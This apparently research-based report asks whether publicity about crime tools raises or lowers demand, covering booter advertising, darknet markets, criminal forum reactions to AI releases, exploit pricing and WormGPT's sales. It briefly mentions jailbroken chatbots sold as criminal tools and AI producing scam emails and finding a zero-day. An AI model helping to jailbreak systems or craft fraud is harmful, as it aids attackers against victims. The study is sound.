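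| Slope of the attack trend | 2017 | During the advertisements | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 3.2 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| US | 5.3 | 6.8 | +1.5 |

Applying the difference-in-differences formula to the slopes gives −3.3 − 1.5 = −4.8, which means the UK trend was 4.8 points lower than it would have been if it had changed as the US trend did. If UK growth had instead sped up by the same proportion as US growth, its slope would have reached about 4.1, and the estimated effect would be −4.2. The choice of assumption matters much less here than in the invented example of the two servers.

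UK attacks stopped growing but did not fall. Collier and colleagues infer that the warnings kept new customers out while existing ones carried on. The number of attacks stayed flat until August, about two months after the campaign ended, then spiked and began to grow again.

The study's honeypots show where victims are, so the researchers had to assume that most attackers live in the same country as their victims. They support this assumption with earlier work showing that attacks peak at times that depend on the local time zone. The study also covers only one campaign in one country, so anything else that affected only the UK in those months would look like an effect of the advertisements.

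One possible explanation is that a UK court sentenced a 19-year-old on December 19, 2017, just before the campaign, for offences connected with a large booter called vDOS. In the study's model, UK attacks were about 20% below the expected level for the next three weeks. That period overlaps with the start of the advertisements, but a three-week dip can't explain why UK attacks stayed flat into the summer. Police also shut down Webstresser, then the largest booter, in April 2018. Its closure can't easily account for the difference either, because US attacks fell by 24% for four weeks while the UK decline was smaller and not statistically significant.

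The same study covers a case in which criminals lost their own advertising. In October 2016 the forum HackForums closed its booter section and banned advertisements for the services. Recorded attacks were about 30% below the expected level for 13 weeks, although the ban did not shut down any booters. Customers had lost a place to find booters, compare them and share tips. The ban may not explain the whole drop, however, because police had arrested the alleged operators of vDOS in September, and a week before the ban an enormous attack had knocked Twitter and Netflix offline.

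News coverage of trials had no consistent effect on attacks. But the researchers looked for periods when attacks fell well below the modelled trend and matched those periods to events, so they would have missed a story that brought booters new customers. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that some messages reduce demand than that none increase it. The one large increase it reports followed the Webstresser takedown, when attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146%, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

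### A life sentence and a rise in drug sales

Silk Road was the first large drug market on the darknet, the part of the internet that people reach through the anonymity network Tor. The FBI closed it in 2013, and in May 2015 a US judge sentenced its founder, Ross Ulbricht, to life in prison without parole. The judge meant the sentence as a warning to others.

In *We know where you are, what you are doing*, Ladegaard (2018) tracked daily trade on two other darknet markets for ten months. Trade rose after periods of heavier media coverage, and also after Ulbricht's conviction and his sentencing. A *WIRED* article on Boston College's website gives figures for Agora, then the largest such market. Agora required buyers to leave feedback, so Ladegaard could estimate sales from the reviews and listed prices. Within two weeks of the sentence, daily sales by vendors shipping from the US rose from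 less than $40,000 to more than $100,000, and international sales rose from $100,000 to $250,000.

Ladegaard also collected 310 articles about Silk Road and similar markets. Sales were higher in weeks with more articles, even when the news was about police action. He thinks this is probably because more people learned from the coverage that these markets exist. The warning in such news seems to have had little effect on existing users. In forum discussions they called Ulbricht careless and "in over his head", so they could believe that a more careful person would get away with it.

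The study has no comparison group, since news of the sentence could reach customers of every darknet market. Some of the new sales on Agora may have come from buyers who left competing sites, and a growing market may also attract more articles. Ladegaard points out that the sentence may have prevented an even larger rise. If so, the sales figures combine a deterrent effect and an advertising effect, and the data don't show the size of either.

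Jardine, Cruz and Kissel (2022), in *Media coverage of darknet market closures*, tried to separate the two by analysing the wording of the coverage. They collected 406 media stories and 47 press releases about six police operations against darknet markets. They marked sentences that could deter readers, such as a mention of a long prison term, and sentences that could attract them, such as a description of the profits or of how to use Tor, and scored the strength of each from 1 to 5. In the table below, a positive balance means deterrent content outweighed attractive content in the media stories. The other columns show what happened in the US after each operation.

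| Operation | Balance of media coverage | Google searches about the dark web | Tor connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marco Polo, October 2013 | +0.09 | Jump | Drop |
| Commodore, February 2014 | +0.02 | Jump | Modest rise |
| Onymous, November 2014 | +0.12 | Jump | Drop |
| Bayonet/GraveSac, July 2017 | +0.03 | Jump | Modest rise |
| SaboTor, March 2019 | −0.02 | Drop | Modest rise |
| Darknet, September 2019 | −0.10 | No clear change | Drop |

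If framing drove behaviour, interest should fall after deterrent coverage and rise after attractive coverage, but searches did nearly the reverse. Jardine and colleagues suggest that the novelty wore off, and that by 2019 most people who might be curious about the dark web had already heard of it. Tor connections fit the prediction somewhat better. They dropped after the two operations with the most deterrent coverage, but also after Operation Darknet, which had the most attractive coverage, and the researchers count only two of the six cases as a real fit.

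The result also depends on which texts one uses. In the official press releases about Operation Onymous, attractive content outweighed deterrent content, so an analysis of press releases alone would have predicted a rise in Tor use. Tor connections are also a poor measure of drug buying, because more than 90% of users on an average day are visiting ordinary websites. Each operation closed at least one market, so the means of buying drugs changed along with the publicity. Jardine and his co-authors also cite a study of the markets around Operation Onymous, which found little sign that the publicity attracted customers in the short run.

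### DeepNude

DeepNude, an AI app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, was already on sale, but few people had heard of it before the technology site Motherboard exposed it in June 2019. The article was highly critical, but so many people then visited the app's website that it went down. The developers withdrew the app the next day, saying that they had underestimated the demand and that people were too likely to misuse it. Copies continued to circulate online.

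The app was the same before and after the article, so the surge is good evidence that hostile coverage can send people to a product. But any visitor may have been a customer, a reporter or just curious, so the surge is a poor measure of uptake. The same publicity also led the developers to stop selling the app. Press coverage of WormGPT, a criminal chatbot, raises a similar question about whether its audience became users.

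### Why a warning can raise or lower demand

The police advertisements and the news of Ulbricht's sentence both carried a warning about the law, yet demand stopped growing in one case and rose in the other. Part of the explanation may be who received the message. The number of customers for an illegal service is roughly

customers = people who know about it × share of them willing to buy

If people believe a warning, it lowers the share of them willing to buy, but news coverage also raises the number who know what is being sold. In an invented example, 1,000 people know about a service and 10% of them buy it, giving 100 customers. A frightening news story cuts that share to 6% but doubles the number who know, giving 120 customers. If the same warning reaches only people already searching for the service, the audience stays at 1,000 and customers fall to 60. This assumes that newcomers are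 as willing to buy as the people who already knew. If they are much less willing, the news story could reduce demand too.

The National Crime Agency's advertisements appeared only when someone searched for booters, so almost nobody learned about the services from them. Reports of Ulbricht's sentence, however, reached a huge general audience, and *WIRED*'s story alone had more than half a million reads. This difference in new awareness would also explain why the search response to darknet takedowns faded, since a story can't add much awareness once most potential customers know about the markets.

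The messages also differed in content. Many booter users thought they were doing nothing seriously illegal, and the advertisements corrected that belief. Collier and colleagues believe the campaign worked for this reason, not because users recalculated their chances of being caught. People who buy heroin on an anonymous market presumably know that it is illegal. They could learn from Ulbricht's sentence only that the penalty was severe, and they had a ready explanation for why it wouldn't happen to them.

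The two cases differed in both audience and content, so they can't show how much framing matters by itself. A police force could isolate the effect of framing by showing different wordings to searchers at random, for example one about the law and another about how easily investigators can trace customers.

These cases suggest that the same announcement about AI capabilities could have opposite effects on different readers. A report that a criminal AI tool is unreliable and easy to trace might discourage someone who was about to pay for it, but tell many others that such a tool exists. Casual users are probably the most responsive to both effects. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), Cambridge researchers who study booters argue that it would be a win in itself if booters became niche services for committed criminals instead of easy tools for teenagers and gamers. Committed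 criminals have stronger reasons to look for new tools regardless of press coverage, so results from teenagers buying $10 attacks are a weak guide to what they will do.

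## How criminal forums react to news about AI

Criminals use online forums to trade, ask for help and argue. Their dated posts show what they discuss after an AI company releases a model or the press reports an AI-assisted attack. The posts are evidence of interest rather than of purchases or attacks. Even interest is hard to measure, since published counts of AI-related discussion range from about two dozen threads a month to more than 17 million posts.

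### How researchers study forums

A forum is divided into boards on broad subjects, and each board contains threads of one or more posts. Researchers collect the posts with a scraper, a program that visits the pages and saves the text. Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive with more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. That is too much to read, so they narrowed it down in several steps, each of which affects the result.

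The researchers started with 13 search terms, including "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". They included every thread with at least one match, and every thread on any board whose name matched. This produced 808,526 threads up to December 10, 2025. They then removed threads from before November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, which left 97,895. Nearly nine in ten of the original threads were older than ChatGPT, which suggests that words such as "model" and "prompt" match many discussions unrelated to chatbots. The remaining 97,895 threads are the pool the researchers searched, and only some of them are actually about AI.

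The researchers sorted this pool with a topic model, a program that converts each thread into numbers representing its meaning and groups threads whose numbers are close together. It formed 122 groups, which the researchers inspected and named, identifying 11 about AI. Threads that fit no group went into a leftover category, which included 43.7% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI. The monthly topic counts therefore understate interest in AI, though they can still show when it rose or fell. New subjects are especially easy to miss because a group needed at least ten threads, which is a drawback for studying reactions to news.

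Two researchers also analyzed 3,203 threads by hand: 300 drawn at random across forums and dates, 300 drawn from across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model picked because they seemed to concern "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI model in plain language). About a fifth of the model's picks were irrelevant. The relevant ones were misleading on their own, because the random samples showed more common uses of AI that the researchers had not thought to ask the model to find. One of the researchers then read more than 20,000 further discussions.

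The archive covers forums that anyone can join, so it provides little evidence about closed groups or the most capable attackers. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) included forums such as Exploit and XSS, which admit members only by invitation or after vetting. They entered a question about malicious uses of AI into the security company Flare's search tool, which returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. After reviewing a summary of each thread, they kept 163 threads from 21 forums, with 2,264 messages. They excluded threads about sexual images, AI-run cryptocurrency investment and long lists of free tools.

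This sample is too small and selective to show trends in message volume, but it does show how experienced criminals talk about AI. Some participants may not be criminals. Police and security companies place analysts on these forums, and the analysts have to post regularly to seem credible. Dupont and colleagues don't know how many messages came from them. Analysts who follow AI news for work may well bring it up more often than criminals do, which would make criminals look more responsive to publicity than they are.

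### From excitement to routine coding

Hughes and colleagues found a burst of threads about ChatGPT after its release. Around the time rival models such as Claude 2 and Google's Bard appeared, forum members also discussed chatbot quality, the future of search engines, automated article writing and AI text detection. In 2023 many saw a great leap in technology. They became more sceptical after trying the tools, especially about coding, and later threads were often neutral or negative. From mid-2025 many worried about losing programming work to AI, and threads on that subject increased sharply around the releases of Claude 4 and GPT-5.

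However, discussion doesn't reliably jump when a company releases a model. The number of threads about image generation stayed fairly steady while new image models came out. Mentions of Claude grew slowly for years with hardly any bursts, although Anthropic released several versions in that time. Threads about jailbreaks and the resale of OpenAI credit didn't increase until a few months after ChatGPT's release. Members had certainly heard of ChatGPT by then, so they may have started looking for ways around its restrictions and fees only after trying it. WormGPT never appeared in as many as 25 threads at a time, despite its press coverage.

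Discussion of a technique can also decline because the technique works. Threads about automated article writing peaked early and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues suggest that members shared methods until the methods worked, and then had less to discuss. If so, thread counts were highest when few people had mastered the technique, and their later decline was not evidence that criminals were giving it up.

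The researchers later extended their data to July 10, 2026. From January, forum members began using Claude widely for coding, as legitimate programmers did around the same time. They mostly used it for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs, and those who could already program benefited most. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. Others finished AI-assisted projects but couldn't make money from them, or complained that their AI-written code had become hard to maintain. On the forums most devoted to coding, many members still saw using AI as a betrayal of the craft.

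Publicity is probably not the main reason for this change. Claude had been on the market for years, and forum members started using it when working programmers elsewhere did, which suggests that they adopted it because it had become more useful. But the updated models also made news, so publicity may also have had some effect.

The extension added 77,395 threads, bringing the pool to 175,290. The added threads average about 11,000 a month, compared with about 2,600 a month before. Hughes and colleagues don't explain this jump. Members may have been discussing AI much more, but the forums were also filling up with posts written by chatbots, and the archive itself may have grown.

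### The record month of February 2026

NordLayer's *The release of Claude Opus 4.6 correlates with a record rise* (2026) links model releases to criminal discussion more directly. NordLayer, which sells network security, counted posts that named ChatGPT, Claude or another major AI product on underground forums and on Telegram, a messaging app with large public channels. The data run from January 2024 to May 2026. The number of posts rose by around 11% on average after a new model came out, and usually returned to normal within a few weeks. In February 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it was 44% higher than in January. It then stayed at roughly 2,500 posts a month through May.

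If the February count was close to 2,500, the January count was about 1,700, and an 11% rise from that level is fewer than 200 posts across all the forums and channels. NordLayer doesn't report how much the count varies in months without a major release, so it is hard to know whether an 11% rise is unusual. AI companies also release models so often that the weeks after one release may overlap with the weeks before the next.

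NordLayer acknowledges that its data show how often people discuss AI, not why. It attributes the February increase to wide public interest and notes that discussion was already elevated before the release. Yet in describing its method, it calls sustained high volume "a reliable proxy for market activity". There is reason to doubt that, because discussion of automated article writing fell while the practice probably spread.

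The series also has no control group. Posts on the same forums about subjects other than AI would show whether members, or the company's scrapers, were simply more active that month. Posts from ordinary online communities would show whether criminals react more strongly than other people. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of posts on the discussion site Reddit, suggests that a jump is normal, because it found peaks that coincided with major announcements, including the releases of GPT-4 and Llama 2. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), which covers online creative communities, found that conversations about what AI can do reached 291 in February 2023, about 17 times their level before ChatGPT. Its researchers caution that many factors could have influenced such shifts.

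If criminal forum members reacted to AI releases no more strongly than illustrators did, publicity would still have influenced them. But the increase in discussion would be poor evidence that they saw a new criminal opportunity, because people with no interest in crime were talking about the same releases.

A release gives people a product as well as news. The earlier increases faded within weeks, as expected if members were reacting to news. The February increase lasted, and it came just as Hughes and colleagues observed members taking up Claude for coding. Many of the later posts were therefore probably about a tool that members were using, although further AI news that spring may also have kept the number up. For this reason, the record month is weaker evidence that publicity has an effect than the small, short-lived increases before it.

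NordLayer separately counted posts that contain both an AI term and a crime term, which now average about 500 a month. Between 2025 and the first five months of 2026, the monthly averages for posts about AI and phishing (deceptive messages meant to steal passwords or money) and for posts about purpose-built criminal chatbots both rose by about 45%. Phishing posts went from about 41 to 61 a month (497 and 303 in total), and chatbot posts from about 13 to 19 (155 and 93 in total). NordLayer describes phishing as the fastest-growing category and says that discussion of criminal chatbots has stalled, but its figures don't support this contrast.

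### A fraud forum before and after ChatGPT

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, scraped nine communities about fraud on Dread, a Reddit-like discussion forum on the Tor network. Their data contain 373,024 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026, including almost five years from before ChatGPT. They searched for 32 AI-related expressions and narrowed ambiguous ones, so that "GitHub Copilot" counted but "copilot" alone did not. Only 1,102 posts and comments matched, or 0.30% of the total.

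In the 58 months before ChatGPT's release there were 83 matches, or 1.4 a month. Afterward there were 1,019, which the study reports as 29.1 a month, a 20-fold increase. That rate assumes 35 months, but about 38 passed between the release and the end of January 2026, which makes the rate about 27 a month and the increase about 19-fold.

Some increase was inevitable because the most common search term, "ChatGPT", didn't exist before the release. Without the 375 matches for that word, the monthly rate would still have risen more than elevenfold. Forum growth could also explain part of the increase, since the comparison uses the number of mentions rather than their share of all posts. As in other studies of ChatGPT's release, the effects of the product can't be separated from those of the publicity.

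The differences between communities are more informative. One hacking community accounted for 62% of all AI mentions. The bank-fraud and money-laundering communities had only eight between them. The first came 18 months after ChatGPT's release in the bank-fraud community and 27 months after it in the laundering community. Both communities are small, but together they would have had about 30 mentions at the rate found in the general-fraud and refund-scam communities. Their members had presumably heard of ChatGPT as early as anyone else, but they seem to have said little about it until somebody found a use for it in their kind of crime, and perhaps even after that.

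Sundriyal and colleagues also compared how many replies posts received. In the communities that deal in stolen card data, where members rarely discussed AI, posts about it received a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts. In the hacking community, where AI was a common subject, there was no significant difference. The researchers see this as a reaction to novelty. Public curiosity about the dark web similarly faded after repeated police operations. This pattern suggests that each new AI story will attract less attention on forums that have already had many.

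### Why the counts range from dozens to millions

Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence, reports by far the largest monthly figure in its *AI Threat Report* (2026). It identified 17,412,884 posts about AI and illicit activity in October 2026, up 97% from 8,837,186 in September. Taken at face value, the October count is thousands of times what NordLayer found in a month.

Repeated advertising explains much of the difference. Flashpoint found 13.6 million posts advertising AI services on Telegram in October, up from 6.3 million in September. If its total includes these posts, their growth accounts for about 85% of the overall increase. Sellers often post the same advertisement in many channels, and Flashpoint warns that the counts don't represent individual people or offers. A hypothetical seller who posts one advertisement in 200 channels three times a day would produce 18,000 posts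 in a month. Fewer than 1,000 such sellers could have written everything Flashpoint counted in October.

Flashpoint changes its search queries over time. Flashpoint (2026) reported that AI-related mentions rose from 362,000 in November 2025 to more than 6 million in December, and took this as a sign that criminals were moving from experiments to operations. Its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) then counted over 22 million posts for the first half of 2026, an average of about 3.7 million a month. A change in the queries or a wave of spam is a more likely explanation for these swings than criminal interest in AI growing about 16-fold in one month and then falling by more than a third.

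The annual total is even harder to reconcile with the monthly ones. Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets* (2026) reports that Flashpoint tracked over 1.5 billion illicit discussions of AI in 2025, peaking at roughly 6 million in December. Twelve months at that peak would total only 72 million, so the two figures can't come from the same count.

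The table below compares the main sources. The monthly figures for Hughes, Sundriyal and Dupont are averages.

| Source | What it counts | Where | Approximate number per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashpoint | Posts about AI and illicit activity | Mostly Telegram | 17,400,000 (October 2026) |
| Hughes and colleagues | Threads that match broad search terms | Open forums | 2,600 (November 2022 to December 2025) |
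| NordLayer | Posts that name major AI products | Forums and Telegram | 2,500 (February to May 2026) |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | Posts and comments that match 32 AI expressions | Nine communities on Dread | 27 (after ChatGPT's release) |
| Dupont and colleagues | Threads judged relevant by researchers | 21 forums | 23 (January to July 2025) |

Counting posts instead of threads affects the totals less than the choice of platform does. The 163 threads that Dupont and colleagues selected contain about 14 messages each, so counting messages would multiply their figure by 14, which is still far short of millions. In November 2025 Flare was collecting about 150,000 posts a day from forums and marketplaces, but it also collected more than 240 million Telegram messages. Totals vary widely even for the same kinds of sources. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* (2026) uses just over 7,400 posts from underground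 forums and Telegram channels.

Counts of AI-related listings fall most when researchers check them by hand. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of AI models without safety restrictions, collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums by searching for the names of such models. Only 32 remained after the researchers filtered for AI-related terms and manually checked the text and images, evidently because many of the names have other meanings. A company that published the initial count would give a very different impression of these forums from one that published the final count.

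A count can still track changes over time if the search terms and monitored sites stay the same. Flashpoint's series doesn't meet that condition. The Dread study comes closest, because it applied one list of terms to the same nine communities throughout.

### When forum members mention the news themselves

Posts that refer to a news story provide better evidence than changes in volume, because they show what the writer was responding to. Dupont and colleagues quote a member of XSS who wrote in January 2025 that there had been "news everywhere recently about a new super smart AI for cybercriminals" called GhostGPT. He couldn't find it and asked whether it existed. Another member replied that it was apparently just a jailbroken version of ChatGPT, available through Telegram. Two weeks later, someone who had "just heard about" a product called darkGPT asked for a link, and another user replied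 that it sounded like marketing aimed at newcomers.

In the GhostGPT case, press coverage clearly led someone to search for a product, but the darkGPT request may have come from hearsay. Both times a more knowledgeable member promptly lowered expectations, so a forum can dampen the effect of publicity as well as spread it.

Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a discussion that began when the administrator of a forum called Rehub posted about an attacker who had used Claude to help break into Mexican government networks and steal data. The attacker had also tried to get information from ChatGPT. Other forum members discussed the story and exchanged what Sophos calls stolen Claude code. Sophos believes the administrator's position gave the story credibility and visibility.

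This thread is useful evidence because a new product can't explain the discussion. The administrator was passing on news of a past attack, and Claude was no more capable or easier to obtain after the post than before it. Sophos doesn't identify the report the administrator relied on, and there is no sign that anyone in the thread went on to attack a target. The story was also about a criminal who had apparently succeeded with AI, which forum members may find more persuasive than a company's demonstration. Their reactions to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026, for example, were mixed.

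Hughes and colleagues found that forum discussions of using voice cloning and fake video to defraud companies were mostly about news reports and included no real accounts of success. Several declining forums also tried to use AI's popularity to revive interest. Some set up chatbots that write posts based on news feeds. On those forums, more press coverage of AI can produce more posts about it even if no human member notices the coverage.

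Publicity therefore starts discussions and sends some people looking for products they have read about. Its effect on the total volume of discussion seems modest and brief. The only estimate for a typical release is NordLayer's 11%, which has no control group and includes the effect of the product itself. Discussion stayed higher for longer when forum members had a tool they could use, as with ChatGPT after 2022 and Claude in 2026. Press coverage probably affects which AI products and attacks criminals discuss in a given week more than it affects their interest in AI over several years.

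Researchers could test whether publicity creates lasting demand by identifying threads that cite a news report and following the members who took part for the next few months. If it does, those members should ask for access, prices and technical help more often than similar members who missed the thread.

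## What attackers buy: exploits, criminal chatbots and resold AI accounts

Purchases are better evidence of demand than forum posts, because anyone can ask about a tool for free. They are harder to observe, though, because buyers usually pay in private. Sellers post their asking prices, but some have nothing to deliver. The most useful evidence comes from exploit markets, chatbots marketed to criminals, and resold accounts with mainstream AI companies.

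### A Russian exploit market

Security researcher Luca Allodi spent about six months building a credible identity before the administrators of a Russian criminal forum let him in. His paper, *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, calls the forum RuMarket because the real name could expose him. He found 89 exploits advertised there between July 2010 and April 2017, covering 57 flaws in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle software.

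The exploits came in 38 packages of three types. A standalone exploit is only the attack code, and the buyer supplies the rest. Some malware comes with an exploit built in. An exploit kit is a web server that customers rent for a week to a month. It tries to exploit visitors' computers and installs the customer's malware when it succeeds.

| Package | Number | Median price | Price range | Average number of exploits |
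|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone exploit | 26 | $3,000 | $100–8,000 | 1.5 |
| Malware with an exploit | 6 | $1,250 | $420–4,000 | 1.5 |
| Exploit kit, about three weeks' rent | 6 | $400 | $150–2,000 | 6.8 |

Few of these goods were new. Half of the standalone exploits reached the market more than 75 days after the flaw became public, and the median for kits was 294 days. In a random sample of 50 posts that mentioned exploits, only one advertised a zero-day. That post drew 44 replies, but Allodi saw no sign that anyone bought the exploit.

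Publishing an exploit's code can make it worthless to sellers, as one of the forum's rules shows. Administrators stopped a seller from charging $3,000 for code that exploited a Windows flaw, because they said it would be public by the next day if it wasn't already. A news story about the flaw would not have had the same effect, because readers would still have needed the code.

Allodi checked the 78 exploits that had gone on sale at least a year earlier against Symantec's attack records and found attacks recorded for 66 of them (85%). In Kenna's data, only 20% of flaws with public exploit code had recorded attacks. The two samples differ, since RuMarket specialized in mass attacks on the consumer software that Symantec monitors best. Even so, an exploit offered for sale seems to be a much stronger sign of attacks than a published one.

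Allodi also estimated how the odds of recorded attacks varied with a package's price and the number of replies to its advertisement. The odds are the chance that attacks occur divided by the chance that they don't. For flaws of similar severity, the result is

odds of attacks = k × replies^1.10 × price^−1.01

where k is a constant. Doubling the replies slightly more than doubles the odds, and doubling the price halves them.

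The link between replies and attacks has likely explanations other than attention leading to attacks. A good exploit attracts both customers and questions from them. Allodi counted replies over the whole life of an advertisement, so some may have come after the attacks began. Only 12 of the 78 exploits had no recorded attacks, and exploits in the same package share one price and one discussion, so the estimate depends on few independent cases. Allodi describes the result as a correlation and says he can't establish cause. The price effect has a similar problem. Kits are both cheap to rent and built for mass attacks, so part of the apparent effect of a low price may come from ease of use.

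### When a new exploit is worth the cost

If criminals could easily switch to any new exploit they heard about, publicity would have a large effect. Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, explain why mass attackers switch so rarely. Their attacker already has working exploits and must decide whether to pay for another one. In the simplest version of the model, the attacker does so only if

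C < r × N × (θ_new − θ_old) × δ/(λ + δ)

C is the cost of the new exploit. On the other side is the extra income it would bring. N is the number of computers in the target population, θ_old is the share that the current exploits can break into, and θ_new is the share after adding the new one. The total income from one computer that nobody ever protects is r. Owners do install patches and antivirus updates, at a rate λ, and the attacker values later income less, at a discount rate δ. The last factor is the share of r that remains after allowing for both. (Elsewhere the paper uses r for income per unit of time, but the inequality balances only if r is a total.)

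Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker targets a million computers and can break into 20% of them. A new exploit would raise this to 25%, and each unprotected computer is worth $1 in total. If λ is 4% a week and δ is 1% a week, the last factor is 1/5. The expected gain is

$1 × 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 1/5 = $10,000

An exploit that costs $15,000 isn't worth buying. If an AI tool lowers the cost to $6,000, it is.

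A news report about the tool can change what the attacker believes about these quantities without directly changing the quantities themselves. An attacker who reads that exploits now cost $6,000 may start a project that turns out to cost him $15,000. He would have spent money and time because of the publicity, and would probably go back to his old exploits. The report could also persuade owners to patch faster. If λ rose to 9% a week, the last factor would fall to 1/10 and the gain to $5,000, too little to justify even the $6,000 exploit.

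The model predicts that mass attackers will normally use one exploit per software version, because a second one reaches no additional computers. It also predicts that they will prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and add new exploits slowly. Allodi and his co-authors tested this with Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers, following each for up to three years. They compared the flaws used against computers that were attacked at least twice. A later attack was more likely to use the same flaw than a new one until more than two years had passed. About 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit.

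The main exception supports the model. Attackers used two flaws in Internet Explorer 7, but the public exploit for one was little more than a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so adding it took almost no extra work. The results for server software were less clear.

The evidence has limits. The researchers' regression explained only about 13% of the variation in the number of attacked computers. Malware that spreads by itself can also keep using an old flaw for years after its makers have lost interest, so a repeated attack doesn't always mean that someone chose to keep using the flaw. The model describes criminals who attack large populations, whereas a spy who needs access to one particular ministry may pay for an exploit that works on only a few machines.

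AI affects the model most directly by lowering C. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of seven publicly available AI models on a critical zero-day in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. AI models could not find the flaw in May 2026, but could find it for $43 in July and $4 in September. Xint sells AI security testing, and its figures exclude the cost of turning the flaw into a dependable attack, which C includes. Still, a fall this large would make many more exploits worthwhile even without press coverage.

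### Zero-day prices

Published prices for zero-days are far higher than those on RuMarket, but many are only offers. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks these prices by the quality of the evidence. Several of its examples involve brokers, which buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments.

| Figure | What it refers to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
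| $900,000 | The security firm Azimuth's work on an iPhone from the San Bernardino terrorism case | Press report with named sources |
| $55 million | Saudi Arabia's payment to the spyware maker NSO | Press report with anonymous sources |
| $20 million | Top offer from the broker Operation Zero | Public offer |
| $2.5 million | The broker Zerodium's offer for an Android exploit | Public offer |
| $30,000 | An exploit for Fortinet's firewall software | Asking price on a forum |

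By this ranking, only the $900,000 payment is a confirmed sale. A broker can advertise a $20 million payout without paying it, and the advertisement brings the broker publicity.

The figures also refer to different products. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) distinguishes between a single flaw, a chain of exploits that takes over a whole device, and access to a target's data. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense publicly offered $7 million for a chain that takes over an iPhone and $9 million for one that works through a text message and requires no action by the victim. According to a US indictment from March 2025, Chinese prices for access to data were $10,000 to $75,000 per compromised email account. A customer who buys access to an account may not care whether the hacker used AI, an expensive zero-day or a stolen password.

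Offers for exploits were already rising before AI began finding large numbers of flaws. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reports that Zerodium's top payout of about $2.5 million had lost its appeal by the mid-2020s. Richer brokers such as Crowdfense had entered the market, and faster updates from Apple and Google had shortened how long an exploit stayed useful.

In 2026, AI could push exploit prices up or down. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) argues that an exploit for software that AI models search intensively is already halfway to being public, so its buyer has to expect that someone else will soon find the same flaw. By contrast, *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, from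 the security company AISLE, argues that brokers' prices rise despite better tools because the hardest flaws remain rare.

None of these works compares actual sale prices before and after the change, so there is no good evidence yet that AI discovery has moved zero-day prices up or down. Even a clear fall would be hard to interpret. Ellis describes the value of a flaw as the expected payoff from lasting access minus various costs, and thinks AI is shortening the time that access lasts. Suppose an exploit is worth $50,000 a month to an intelligence agency. If it lasts 20 months, the agency would pay up to $1 million, ignoring discounting. If AI cuts that to 8 months, the agency would pay at most $400,000. But the agency wants access as much as before and would now need two or three exploits to cover the same 20 months, so it would buy more exploits even though prices had fallen.

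Criminal sites have their own zero-day trade. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) summarizes a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of advertisements from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers and the website software WordPress for 15%. Some sales closed in less than six hours, which suggests that some buyers already knew what they wanted. The researchers did not confirm that the exploits worked, and advertisements show only what sellers hope to sell. But the leading targets were widely used products, as they were on RuMarket and as the work-averse model would predict.

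### WormGPT's rise and closure

WormGPT became famous while it was on sale, so it is a more direct test of how publicity affects purchases. Krebs on Security (2023) traced it to a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. He had sold malware on HackForums under the name Last, and at first he offered WormGPT only there. He advertised it as an alternative to ChatGPT that would help with illegal work. Licences cost €500 to €5,000.

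In July 2023 the security firm SlashNext tested WormGPT by asking it for a scam email that would pressure an employee into paying a fake invoice. SlashNext called the result unsettling and "remarkably persuasive", and extensive press coverage followed. WormGPT's Telegram channel, where the developers sold licences, gained thousands of followers.

At the end of July the developers complained on their channel that the media had portrayed WormGPT as malicious from the beginning, and said its earlier name, "blackhatgpt", had been a joke. This was hard to reconcile with their launch advertisement, which had promised help with "all sorts of illegal stuff". By August 8 the programmer was telling Krebs that he had blocked subjects such as ransomware and financial crime and wanted to serve legitimate researchers. On criminal forums, Last was still promising customers malware that most antivirus programs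 would miss.

The developers closed the project that August. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study of chatbots and similar AI services for criminals, reports that the developers blamed media pressure. As with DeepNude, coverage brought the product a large audience and then helped drive it off the market.

### How many people paid

The number of Telegram followers is weak evidence of sales, since many may only have been curious. The programmer told Krebs that roughly 200 customers had paid. He had an obvious reason to overstate the number, although he claimed he wasn't doing it for the money.

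Payment records are better evidence. Bitcoin and Ethereum transactions are public, and Lin and colleagues found one address on each network that WormGPT used. The two addresses received 84 payments between July 20 and September 12, 2023. Even if each payment came from a different follower and the channel had only 2,000 followers, about 4% of followers would have paid. The number of customers could be higher than 84, because WormGPT may have had other addresses, or lower, because some payments may have been renewals.

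The study puts the revenue at $28,325, which appears to be a mistake. The payments amount to 0.241 bitcoin and 2.41 ether, Ethereum's currency. Bitcoin traded at roughly $25,000 to $30,000 during those weeks, so the bitcoin payments were worth about $6,000 to $7,300. The study gives $26,783. That is close to the price of one whole bitcoin in mid-October 2023, when the researchers stopped collecting advertisements, and the $1,542 they give for the ether payments is close to the price of one whole ether. It looks as if they added the two exchange rates together. Multiplying each rate by the number of coins gives

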